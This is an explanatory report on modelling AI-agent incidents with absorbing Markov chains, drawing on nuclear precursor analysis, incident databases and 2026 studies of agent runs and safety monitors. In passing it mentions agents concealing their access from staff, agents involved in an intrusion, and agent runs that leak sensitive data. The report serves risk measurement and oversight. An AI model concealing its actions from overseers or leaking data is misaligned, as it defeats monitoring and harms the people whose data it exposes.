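Each entry is the expected number of hours that the event spends in the column's state before it ends, as *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) explains. An event that starts in K spends an average of 1 hour there and 0.2 hours in U, because it has a 10% chance of reaching U, where the average stay is two hours. The mean duration of a critical event is the sum of the row, 1.2 hours.

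Multiplying the hours in each state by that state's rate into S, then adding the results, gives the probability of escalation. From K it is 1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, which is also the value the time-dependent formula approaches as time increases. From U it is 2 × 0.1 = 20%. In matrix form, (−T)⁻¹D gives the eventual probability of every ending. *Multi-Absorbing Phase-Type Distributions for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data* (Qiao, Surya and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from first-step equations and applies it to an invented hospital with four stages of illness and three kinds of discharge, whose probabilities are 38.4%, 28.2% and 33.5%.

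T has an inverse as long as the process is certain to reach an absorbing state from every transient state. If an analyst creates two states that lead only to each other, an event could move between them forever, and T would have no inverse. An error when inverting T therefore usually means that the model is missing a transition.

Multiplying by (−T)⁻¹ a second time gives the mean duration for each ending separately. Events that end in containment last an average of 1.16 hours, and those that end in a serious incident last three hours, because every serious incident passes through both K, where the average stay is one hour, and U, where it is two. A response plan designed around the overall mean of 1.2 hours would therefore allow too little time for events that end in a serious incident.

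Qiao and colleagues also warn that different chains can produce the same times and endings. Records of only the serious incidents are even less informative. Suppose that events left K at a total rate of 0.5 per hour instead of 1, and left U at a rate of 1 instead of 0.5, with the same probabilities for where they go next. The formula for S would not change, but the average critical event would last 2.1 hours instead of 1.2. To find out which stage is slower, an analyst also needs records of the contained events, and preferably of when each event entered U.

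### What faster response buys

The escalation probability in this chain is the product of two shares, the share of events in K that reach U and the share of events in U that reach S:

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

The rate from U to C describes how fast staff contain an event once its effects have crossed the boundary. The table shows what happens when this rate halves or doubles while the others stay the same.

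| Rate from U to C, per hour | S by 2 hours | S by 4 hours | S eventually | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 1.33 hours |
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.20 hours |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.11 hours |

Doubling the speed of response prevents almost half of the serious incidents but shortens the average event by only about five minutes, so measuring only average duration would miss most of the improvement. The probability of a serious incident differs between slow and fast responders by only 0.3 percentage points after two hours, compared with 2.2 points eventually. A two-hour exercise would therefore underestimate the benefit of responding faster.

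Response inside the boundary matters about as much in this example. Doubling the rate from K to C, from 0.9 to 1.8, would reduce the escalation probability to 1.05%, slightly less than doubling the rate from U to C. Doubling both would reduce it to about 0.6%. The better investment depends on the cost of each improvement and on the real rates, which an analyst would have to estimate from records of earlier events.

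Only the ratios between competing rates affect the eventual probability. If the agents caused harm twice as fast once outside the boundary, at 0.2 per hour instead of 0.1, the escalation probability would rise to 3.3%, the same as if staff were half as fast. If all four rates doubled, the probability would remain at 2%, but everything would happen in half the time, so 1.5% of events would reach S within two hours instead of four.

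### From one event to a year

Suppose that critical events begin independently of one another at an average rate of five a year, and that each has a 2% chance of ending in a serious incident. If there are n events in a year, the probability that none of them escalates is 0.98ⁿ. The number of events has a Poisson distribution with a mean of five, so the probability of a year without a serious incident is:

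Σ e^(−5) 5ⁿ/n! × 0.98ⁿ = e^(−5) × e^(5 × 0.98) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 90.5%

The probability of at least one serious incident in the year is therefore 9.5%. With exactly five events every year, it would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Using the eventual 2% is reasonable because these events last about an hour, so very few are still open when the year ends. The annual probability would be 15.4% with the slower response in U and 5.4% with the faster one.

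The result has the same form as that of the simplest Markov model, which has one working state and one absorbing state. If the rate of absorption is λ, the forward equations give a probability of absorption by time t of 1 − e^(−λt). Here λ is 0.1 per year. Nardin and colleagues show that the usual calculation of earthquake risk corresponds to this two-state chain.

Akar and Ulukus (2026), in *Distribution of Age of Information in the Erlang Loss System*, also model a single episode first and then derive long-run results from it. They study how out of date a monitor's information becomes while it waits for new data. An absorbing chain represents the wait for one fresh update, and the average over many waits describes the whole system. This keeps the model small, but it works for critical events only if one event does not change the rates of the next.

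### Why a single absorbing state makes harm certain

The chain for one critical event has two absorbing states, C and S, and the probability of eventually reaching S is 2%. To model the whole life of the system instead, an analyst can add a state, N, for normal operation. Critical events begin from N at a rate of five a year, and containment returns the system to N instead of ending the process. S is now the only absorbing state, and the system can reach it from every other state.

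In this chain, the probability that a serious incident eventually occurs is 1. Whatever state the system is in at the start of a year, it has at least about a 9.5% chance of reaching S within that year. The probability of avoiding S for n years is therefore at most about 0.905ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The probability of a serious incident is 63% within ten years and 99.3% within fifty. The first serious incident occurs after an average of fifty critical events, or ten years and 60 hours.

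The same argument works for any finite chain with constant rates and a single absorbing state that every other state can reach. Over some fixed period, the chance of absorption is above zero from every starting state, so the chance of avoiding absorption falls towards zero as that period repeats. The matrix formula gives the same result, because the probabilities of eventual absorption from each starting state add up to 1 across the absorbing states, and here there is only one.

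An eventual probability of 1 therefore does not indicate how dangerous a system is. If the rate of serious incidents were one in a million years, the eventual probability would still be 1, but the probability within a century would be only 0.01%. Nardin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about buildings, which all eventually collapse in their model, so they look at the probability of collapse within a given period. The certainty follows from how the analyst drew the diagram, so it is not evidence that a particular AI system will cause serious harm.

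The result also depends on the system running forever at the same rates, but real systems go out of service. If the developer retires this one at a rate of 0.2 a year, so that it would run for five years on average, retirement becomes a second absorbing state. Serious incidents occur at a rate of about 0.1 a year, so the probability of one before retirement is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about one in three.

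## Estimating transition rates from few events

The four-state example used invented rates. Its states were an open critical event (K), an unresolved effect outside the developer's systems (U), containment (C) and a serious incident (S). To estimate real rates, an analyst needs a record of which moves occurred and how long events spent in each state.

### Moves divided by time

Suppose that an event stays in state i for s hours and then moves to state j. The probability density of this observation is q_ij e^(−q_i s), where q_i is the total exit rate of state i. Multiplying the densities of all the stays gives the *likelihood*, which measures how probable the whole record is under a given set of rates. Since q_i is the sum of the separate rates, each rate q_ij contributes its own factor:

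q_ij^N × e^(−q_ij R)

Here N is the number of moves from i to j, and R is the total time that all events spent in i, whatever they did next. The logarithm of the factor is N ln q_ij − q_ij R. It is greatest when its derivative, N/q_ij − R, equals zero, which gives the *maximum likelihood estimate*:

q_ij = N/R

*A novel method and comparison of methods for constructing Markov bridges* (2023) gives the same formula for any chain under continuous observation.

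Consider an invented record of 40 critical events. Staff contained 36 of them directly. The other 4 passed through U, where they spent 8 hours in total, before staff contained them too. None became a serious incident. If the 40 events also spent 40 hours in K altogether, the estimates per hour are:

| Move | N | R (hours) | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K to C | 36 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.25 |
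| K to U | 4 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| U to C | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.14 to 1.28 |
| U to S | 0 | 8 | 0 | up to 0.37 |

The intervals are based on a Poisson model of N over a fixed number of hours. They exclude any rate at which a count this low or lower, or this high or higher, would have a probability below 2.5%. The last row has only an upper limit, so its cutoff is 5%. The relative standard error of a rate is roughly 1/√N, so it is about 50% with four moves, however many hours they took, and about 10% with 100 moves.

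### What a record without serious incidents can support

An estimate of zero for the move from U to S would make serious incidents impossible, and four events cannot support such a conclusion. Analysts instead calculate how high the escalation probability could be before a record without harm became surprising. If each event escalates with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n events does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

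p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 events the limit is 7.2%. The true probability could well be much lower, but even at 2% a developer would have a 45% chance of seeing no escalations in 40 events. For the last step alone, from U to S, the record contains only four cases, so the limit is 53%.

When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, so an analyst needs about 3,000 events without harm to support a limit of 0.1%. A developer with twenty critical events a year would take 150 years to collect them. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. If the 40 events came from ten flaws, and the four events from each flaw were bound to end the same way, the record would contain only ten independent cases and the limit would be 26%.

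### Adding prior information

A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what is known about the rate before seeing the record. A gamma distribution is convenient for this, because its density is proportional to q^(a−1) e^(−bq). Multiplying it by the likelihood factor q^N e^(−qR) gives q^(a+N−1) e^(−(b+R)q), which is another gamma distribution, with a + N in place of a and b + R in place of b. Its mean is:

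(a + N)/(b + R)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of *a* moves in *b* hours. The table applies three priors to the rate from U to S, where the data show zero moves in 8 hours.

| Prior | Mean before the data | Mean after the data | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move in 1 hour | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1 move in 10 hours | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| 1 move in 100 hours | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

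The three analysts' final means differ by a factor of twelve, although they all saw the same record. After 1,000 hours in U without a serious incident, all three means would be about 0.001. With only 8 hours, the estimate mostly reflects the prior, so the analyst has to justify the prior with outside evidence or expert judgement.

### Multiplying the stages

Splitting escalation into stages may appear to give a tighter limit from the same 40 events. Four of the 40 (10%) reached U, and the upper limit for the last step is 53%. Multiplying the two gives 5.3%, which is lower than the 7.2% limit obtained without stages.

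This improvement is not real, because the calculation treats the 10% as exact when its upper limit is 21%. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 11%, which is too cautious, since both probabilities are unlikely to be that high at once. A better method gives each step a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability. Beta distributions with parameters 5 and 36 for the first step and 1 and 4 for the second have these upper limits, 21% and 53%. The product of the two probabilities then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 40, whose upper limit is again 7.2%. Dividing the 40 events into stages therefore adds no information about the overall probability.

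Dividing the path into stages helps when the analyst has separate evidence about one stage. Suppose the developer runs 96 exercises that start in U, and staff contain every one. The last step then has 100 cases without harm, and the limit for the whole path falls to about 0.4%.

The reliability of that figure depends on how closely the exercises match real events. Suppose that agents conceal their access from staff in one real case in ten, that half of these cases end in a serious incident, and that no exercise includes concealment. The probability of the last step is then at least 5%. If 10% of events reach U, the escalation probability is at least 0.5%, which is above the calculated limit. Running more exercises of the same kind would lower that limit further without changing the real risk.

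### Unfinished events and occasional checks

*Censoring* is the end of observation before the outcome is known. Suppose that a fifth event had reached U and was still open after six hours, when the analyst closed the record. Those six hours count toward R, because the event could have left U during them, but they add nothing to N. The estimated rate of containment from U falls from 4/8 to 4/14, or 0.29 per hour. Dropping the unfinished event would overstate how quickly staff contain events, since long events are the most likely to be unfinished.

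This correction works only if the reason observation ended is unrelated to how the event would have turned out. If a company stops publishing details once it expects a lawsuit, the unfinished events in the public record will tend to be the worst ones.

Staff also miss transitions when they check the system only at intervals. In the four-state chain, 10% of critical events pass through U. Hourly checks would find only 7.6% of critical events in U, because the rest of that 10% enter and leave between two checks. Checks every eight hours would find 0.4%. The missed events would look as if staff had contained them directly from K, so an analyst relying on the eight-hour checks would conclude that effects almost never spread outside the developer's systems.

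Analysts can partly correct for this with the *EM algorithm*, which *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020) applies to this problem. The algorithm starts with a guess at the rate matrix. Given the states that staff saw, it calculates the expected number of moves and the expected hours in each state between checks. It then divides moves by hours to get better rates, and repeats until the rates settle.

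Sometimes no rate matrix fits the observed probabilities exactly. Suppose that staff check once an hour whether a monitoring tool is on. A working tool is off at the next check with probability a, and a tool that is off is on again with probability b. *Recombination in discrete and continuous time from the viewpoint of Markov embedding* (2026) credits the solution for two states to the mathematician Kendall. The rate of switching off is:

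−ln(1 − a − b) × a/(a + b)

The formula for the rate of switching on has b in place of the a in the numerator. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the rates of switching off and on are 0.40 and 1.21 per hour. Both are about twice the hourly probabilities because the tool often switches off and on again between checks. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.6, then 1 − a − b is negative and has no real logarithm, so no rate matrix can produce these probabilities. In the long run, such a tool would be off 54% of the time. If a tool starts on and its rates are constant, its chance of being off rises toward 54% without exceeding it, so that chance cannot be 70% after an hour. The tool might be running on a timer, or the estimates of a and b might come from too few checks.

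Small samples can cause the same problem in larger chains. *From empirical data to continuous Markov processes* (2015) states that no rate matrix exists if a move has zero probability in one step but is possible in several. Hourly records of critical events could easily show this pattern. Staff might see one event go from K to U and another from U to S, but none go from K to S within an hour, because that has a probability of only 0.3%. The analyst then has to choose the rate matrix that fits best. *Embedding of sub-stochastic matrices* (Baake and Swinsburg, 2026) studies the same problem for tables that leave out the absorbing state, which an analyst can restore by adding one state for the missing probability.

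### How nuclear regulators use precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident damaged a reactor core. Through the program, the NRC tries to estimate the probability of a severe accident from events that stopped short of one. A *precursor* is an event that could be part of a sequence leading to core damage, such as a loss of external power or the failure of a safety system.

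When a precursor begins with an initiating event, such as a reactor shutdown, the program estimates a *conditional core-damage probability*, which the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines as the probability of reaching core damage given that event. This is the nuclear equivalent of an escalation probability. If equipment was out of order but no initiating event occurred, the program calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An initiating event or fault normally counts as a precursor only if the figure calculated for it is at least one in a million.

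The calculation uses an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches at each safety function, depending on whether it works. In a simplified example, a plant loses external power, its emergency generators fail 1% of the time, and operators then fail to restore power in time 10% of the time. This path to core damage has a probability of 0.1%. If the generators actually fail, the analyst sets the probability of that branch to 1, and the conditional probability of core damage rises to 10%.

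An event tree resembles a Markov chain that never returns to an earlier state. Both multiply conditional probabilities along each path and end in outcomes that the analyst treats as final. The tree does not model time, so it gives the probability of core damage but not how soon it would occur. It can also give the same safety function a different failure probability on each path, whereas a Markov chain would need extra states to record the path.

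Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, published the program's first results, for 1969–1979. They examined about 19,400 plant reports, selected more than 500 for closer study and kept 169 as precursors. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, they estimated failure probabilities from the observed failures and an estimate of how often each safety function had to work, including in tests. Routine tests help because they add to the denominator even when nothing fails. Even so, the estimate for one essential system, the backup water supply for cooling, came from only eight events.

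### The dispute over the first results

Adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the 432 reactor-years of operation gave a frequency of severe core damage between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo from the NRC's director of research, reports that the contractors later revised this to between 1.3 and 3.5. Sattison gives a single figure of 2.3 for the same period. The average of the published risk assessments for individual plants was much lower, at about 0.3.

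The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reviewed the most important precursors and concluded that the estimate was too high by a factor of 30. The two sides disagreed most about what might have happened in three events:

| Event | NRC's contractors | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |

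At Browns Ferry, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling. At Rancho Seco, a power failure left operators with false readings, and they were slow to restore cooling. Neither event damaged the core. Both sides knew these outcomes, but their estimates of how close the events came to core damage differ by a factor of about 100 for Browns Ferry and about 700 for Rancho Seco. INPO gave more credit to the operators' ability to improvise and to alternative ways of cooling the reactor.

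The figure of 0.27 for Three Mile Island reflects a dispute about how many reactor-years to count. INPO spread the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of commercial operation, including reactors abroad, instead of the 432 in the American record. Minogue objected that INPO had not searched the additional years for further precursors, and adding unsearched years makes any event rate look lower.

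Minogue also argued that INPO had apparently reached its factor of 30 by leaving out Three Mile Island. Compared like for like, the estimates differed by a factor of four to seven. With all three events included, the contractors' method gave 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years and INPO's gave 0.76. One accident in 432 reactor-years was too little data to determine which was right, since it is compatible with any rate from about 0.06 to 13 per 1,000.

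The three events account for about 84% of the contractors' 4.5. Likewise, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors from 2015–2024 account for about 65% of their total risk. Such an estimate depends on the last steps of a few severe events, so hundreds of minor ones do little to make it more precise. Minogue similarly pointed out that the later steps in event trees rest more on extrapolation and less on observation.

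Mistakes in the trees could also be large. The operator of the La Crosse reactor complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. When the analysts corrected the tree, the conditional probability for one event fell from 1.8% to 0.012%. This is a practical example of the problem with stages, since more data about the wrong branches would not have revealed the error.

INPO also gave credit for improvements made after Three Mile Island. Minogue agreed that the results for 1969–1979 should not be used to predict later risk. The preliminary estimate for 1980–1981 was 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years, and Sattison gives 0.16. Plants had probably become safer, but Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the program's reports because its models and selection rules kept changing. The NRC's 2024 list still gives conditional probabilities of 0.4 for Browns Ferry and 0.3 for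 Rancho Seco.

### AI incident databases as data

The NRC's precursor program relies on unusually complete records. Federal law requires American nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions, and inspectors work permanently at each site. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. In 2024 the program reviewed 165 reports and set aside 141 in the first screening. Its annual report states how long each fault lasted, such as 274 days for a faulty ventilation control at the Catawba plant.

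AI has no comparable public record. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the main databases, including the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as voluntary and crowdsourced. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, which the organisers filter and publish. Wei and Heim find that the entries often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, so they are unlikely to have a developer's internal logs.

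Selective reporting can distort an escalation probability enormously. If the true probability is p, and serious and contained events enter the database with probabilities r_S and r_C, the apparent probability is:

p r_S/(p r_S + (1 − p) r_C)

Suppose that 2% of critical events become serious, and that the database records 80% of the serious events (r_S = 0.8) but only 2% of the contained ones (r_C = 0.02). The escalation probability calculated from the database is then about 45%. An analyst who knew r_S and r_C could correct this figure, but estimating them requires a more complete record to compare with.

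Contained events are the most likely to be missing. Outsiders seldom notice a critical event that staff stop in time, and the developer may have little reason to publicise it. Wei and Heim point to aviation, where NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for the aviation regulator. Because NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity, people are more willing to report. Their reports improve knowledge of how near misses happen, but the fraction of near misses that get reported remains unknown.

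Late discovery makes recent counts of serious incidents too low. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after the breach, and other incidents may take much longer to surface. If delays followed an exponential distribution with a median of six months, a count at the end of a year would include only about 46% of that year's serious incidents. The latest year would look safer than earlier ones even if the incident rate had not changed. Analysts can correct for these delays if each entry gives the dates of the incident and its discovery.

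### The missing denominator

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that even a complete list of harms would not give a rate. If reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be using them twice as much, detecting more failures or reporting more of them. Without a measure of exposure, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

Driving is his main exception, because companies and regulators can count the miles as well as the crashes. The calculation for zero events therefore applies directly. If automated cars drive ten million miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3 serious crashes per million miles. The miles still need to be comparable, since city streets and motorways pose different risks. These counts also give only the frequency of crashes, so an analyst would have to count dangerous situations too to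 estimate how often one becomes a crash.

For most other uses of AI, it is unclear what to count. In healthcare, Santoro considers counting model outputs, clinical decisions that a model assists, or patient encounters in which a model is active. Suppose a hospital has three harmful outcomes in 1,000 such encounters, which involve 5,000 assisted decisions and 200,000 model outputs. The rate is 0.3% per encounter, 0.06% per decision, or 0.0015% per output. All three rates are correct, but hospitals cannot meaningfully compare their rates if they use different denominators. Santoro adds that hospitals could count assisted decisions if they kept better records, although most electronic health records do not yet identify these decisions.

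New reporting rules will mainly improve the count of harms. Wei and Heim list China, the European Union, California and South Korea as the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of November 2025. Santoro expected the European rules to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so providers of those systems may start reporting later than he expected.

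The European definition of a serious incident covers only outcomes that have already occurred. A register that followed it exactly would leave out critical events that were contained, so the apparent probability of escalation would be 100%. California's SB 53 also covers one kind of warning, but not critical events in general. Reports under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, which is enough to count incidents per year, but estimating transition rates requires the times at which each event entered and left each state.

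Santoro concludes that neither the European rules, the OECD's common reporting framework nor the American work on medical devices has solved the denominator problem. Developers could supply much of the missing data from logs of their agents' runs, which can record the attempts that ended safely as well as those that went wrong. For the 40 invented events, a regulator would need records of the 36 direct containments, the 4 cases that passed through U and the 48 hours they took in total, none of which would appear in a register of serious incidents.

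## Markov chains fitted to the runs of AI agents

In 2026 several research groups built Markov models of AI agents' *runs*, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. Most of these models are discrete-time Markov chains, which measure time in steps instead of hours. A step is usually one action and its result.

### Steps and hours

A discrete-time chain has a table of probabilities in place of the rate matrix. Each row lists the chances of moving from one state to each of the others, or of staying put, at the next step, so it sums to one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. They assume a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never recovers from errors, about one run in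 ten avoids failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about six in ten do.

The recovery probability is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 real failed runs, and no response removed the error in any of them. This doesn't show that agents never recover, because runs in which the agent recovered would often have succeeded and so been left out of the sample.

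Counting steps suits agents because they affect the world only by taking actions, and logs nearly always record the order of those actions. Clock time depends partly on things that have little to do with risk, such as hardware speed. But not every step changes something outside the agent. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company renamed a user account, sent a message to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the renaming and the message were the only actions that changed anything outside the agent. The rate of such changes was 2% per action, or 12% if the analyst leaves out the waiting.

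To turn a probability per step into a rate per hour, an analyst needs to know how many steps the agent takes per hour in each state. If the agent takes r_i steps per hour in state i, and each has a probability p_ij of moving it to state j, the transition rate is:

q_ij = r_i × p_ij

This reverses uniformization, using the agent's steps as the clock ticks. It is exact if the steps come at random moments, and close to exact for regular steps if p_ij is small. The pace has to include time spent waiting for programs or people. If several agents work at once, the analyst must also add up their steps.

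The conversion from steps to hours matters because staff respond in clock time. Suppose that an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm at each step and takes 100 steps an hour, while staff contain such agents at a rate of 0.9 an hour. Harm then occurs at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and the escalation probability is 10%. If a new version of the agent works twice as fast, the escalation probability rises to 0.2/1.1, or 18%, but this increase would not appear in a study that counts only steps, because each step is as safe as before.

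### SafetyDrift

An agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. Each step can look harmless when the sequence as a whole leaks data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, model this with an absorbing Markov chain. They describe the state of a run by three variables:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials.
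- Tool use is the most powerful tool it has used so far. The four levels are reading, writing files, running code and using the network.
- Reversibility describes whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

Data exposure and tool use can only rise, so the current state reflects some of what the agent did earlier. Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations of the three variables into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run counts as violated once the agent has read sensitive data or credentials, used the network, and done something irreversible. This level is the chain's only absorbing state.

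Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. They collected 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps, with an average of 8.3. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and a smaller language model labelled the rest. They estimated the per-step probabilities in the table from 285 of the runs.

| From / to | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
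|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

They also fitted a separate chain to each of four types of task, and the results differ enormously.

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Probability of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
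| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% from any level |

The 100% rate for communication tasks is partly due to the study defining violations by which tools the agent used, not what it wrote. If an agent reads customer records, removes all personal details and emails a summary, that counts as a violation even if it was the agent's task. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. They found a similar pattern across task types with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in only 19 runs.

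The overall violation rate also depends on the mix of tasks. It is 52% in this study, where more than half of the runs involved communication or data handling. For a company whose agents spent 90% of their runs on debugging and administration, the same violation rates for each type of task would give an overall rate of about 12%.

### Why "mild" looks more dangerous than "critical"

When Dhodapkar and Pishori pool all task types, a run at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. They explain that mild states occur mostly in task types with high violation rates, while critical states are spread across all types. But within each type, higher levels are more dangerous.

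An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance of a violation per step is 20% from the mild level and 40% from the critical level in communication tasks, and 0.5% and 1% in administration tasks. A violation is then twice as likely from the critical level in both kinds of task. But if communication tasks make up 80% of the steps at the mild level and only 15% of those at the critical level, the pooled chances are about 16% from mild and 7% from critical.

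The rules for the levels probably contribute as well, because they rank states by how much is at stake rather than by how close the agent is to a violation. An agent that has only read sensitive data is at the mild level, but a single email takes it to a violation. An agent that has read credentials and run code is at the critical level, and if it is doing an administrator's work, it might stay there for the whole run without ever using the network.

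The pooled chain fails what reliability engineers call the lumpability condition, because it merges states that lead to a violation at very different rates. Dhodapkar and Pishori used a chi-squared test to check the Markov property, which is that the next risk level depends only on the present one, and the data failed (p < 0.001). The merging may help to explain this result, since earlier levels may carry information about the next one by giving some indication of the type of task.

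The present level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simplest model because it is the fastest and the gains seemed modest. But 75.3% is easy to reach, because the most likely next level in the pooled table is always the present one, so a model that picks the most likely level always predicts no change.

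### Why every agent appears certain to break the rules

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. They attribute this to data exposure and tool use never falling, but the violation is certain because their chain omits task completion as an ending, which makes a violation its only absorbing state. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation.

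If an agent at the critical level violates the rules at 7% of steps, as in the table, and completes its task at 10%, then treating completion as a second absorbing state makes the eventual probability of a violation 0.07/(0.07 + 0.10), or 41%. The five-step figures have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they assume that the agent will take five more steps, and many of these runs were nearly over. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and recommend using probabilities over a limited number of steps.

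### What the monitor detected

The study produced a monitor that looks up the probability of an upcoming violation, given the task type and the current risk level, and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 runs that they had not used for fitting. It detected 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs.

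However, a monitor that simply raised an alarm at the start of every communication and data-handling run, and in no other run, would probably have achieved the same score. The 72 test runs are a fifth of the data, and Dhodapkar and Pishori chose them to have the same mix of task types and violations as the rest. They should therefore include about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and about 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. The simpler monitor would catch 36 of the 38 violations with 4 false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor may be able to distinguish dangerous runs from safe runs of the same type, but its score does not show this.

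*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a predictor that uses the difficulty of each task but no information from the run itself. The study measures how often a predictor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. This predictor scores 94.5% when it compares runs from all tasks, but exactly 50%, no better than chance, when both runs come from the same task. For SafetyDrift, the most informative test would use only the data-handling runs, since no other task type has many runs of both kinds.

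### Separate endings for success and failure

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids the certainty problem by giving success and failure separate absorbing states. The paper introduces a program called TraceToChain, which groups similar steps, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and treats each group as a state. If agents visited state i a total of c_i times and moved from there to state j in c_ij cases, the program estimates the probability of that move as:

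(c_ij + 1)/(c_i + m + 2)

Here m is the number of transient states, and 2 is the number of endings. Adding one to each count gives moves that have not yet been observed a probability above zero.

The fitted chain predicts the probability that a run succeeds within a given number of steps. If M holds the probabilities of moving among the transient states and R those of moving from each transient state to success, the probability of eventual success is (I − M)⁻¹R. This is the discrete-time counterpart of the continuous-time formula (−T)⁻¹D.

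The chain can also predict the results of repeated runs, but only if they are independent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 45% of runs. With three independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 83%, and the chance of three successes is 9%. If the agent instead succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, the chances for three runs at the same randomly chosen task are 50% and 36%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a proof that such hidden differences always lower the chance of at least one success and raise the chance that every run succeeds. Similarly, if a few kinds of task carry most of the risk of harm, many runs of the others add little to the chance of a serious incident.

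TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two checks. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the predicted number of steps before success with the observed numbers. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, compares the chain with one in which the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. In a trial with 15 sets of artificial runs that had this dependence, only the Akaike criterion rejected the simple chain, and it did so every time. A model can therefore predict the timing of success well and still be wrong about how agents move between states.

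The main validation used 400 artificial runs for each of seven agent designs. The program fitted a chain to half of each design's runs and used it to predict the other half. At any number of steps up to 50, the predicted share of successful runs was within 5.3 percentage points of the actual share, and all seven chains passed the tests. But the artificial runs came from absorbing Markov chains with added noise, so the result shows that the program can recover a Markov chain when there is one. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

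The paper's illustrative figures also need careful reading because they are inconsistent for ReAct, a design in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. One set implies an eventual success rate between 29% and 51%, and another gives 5.8%.

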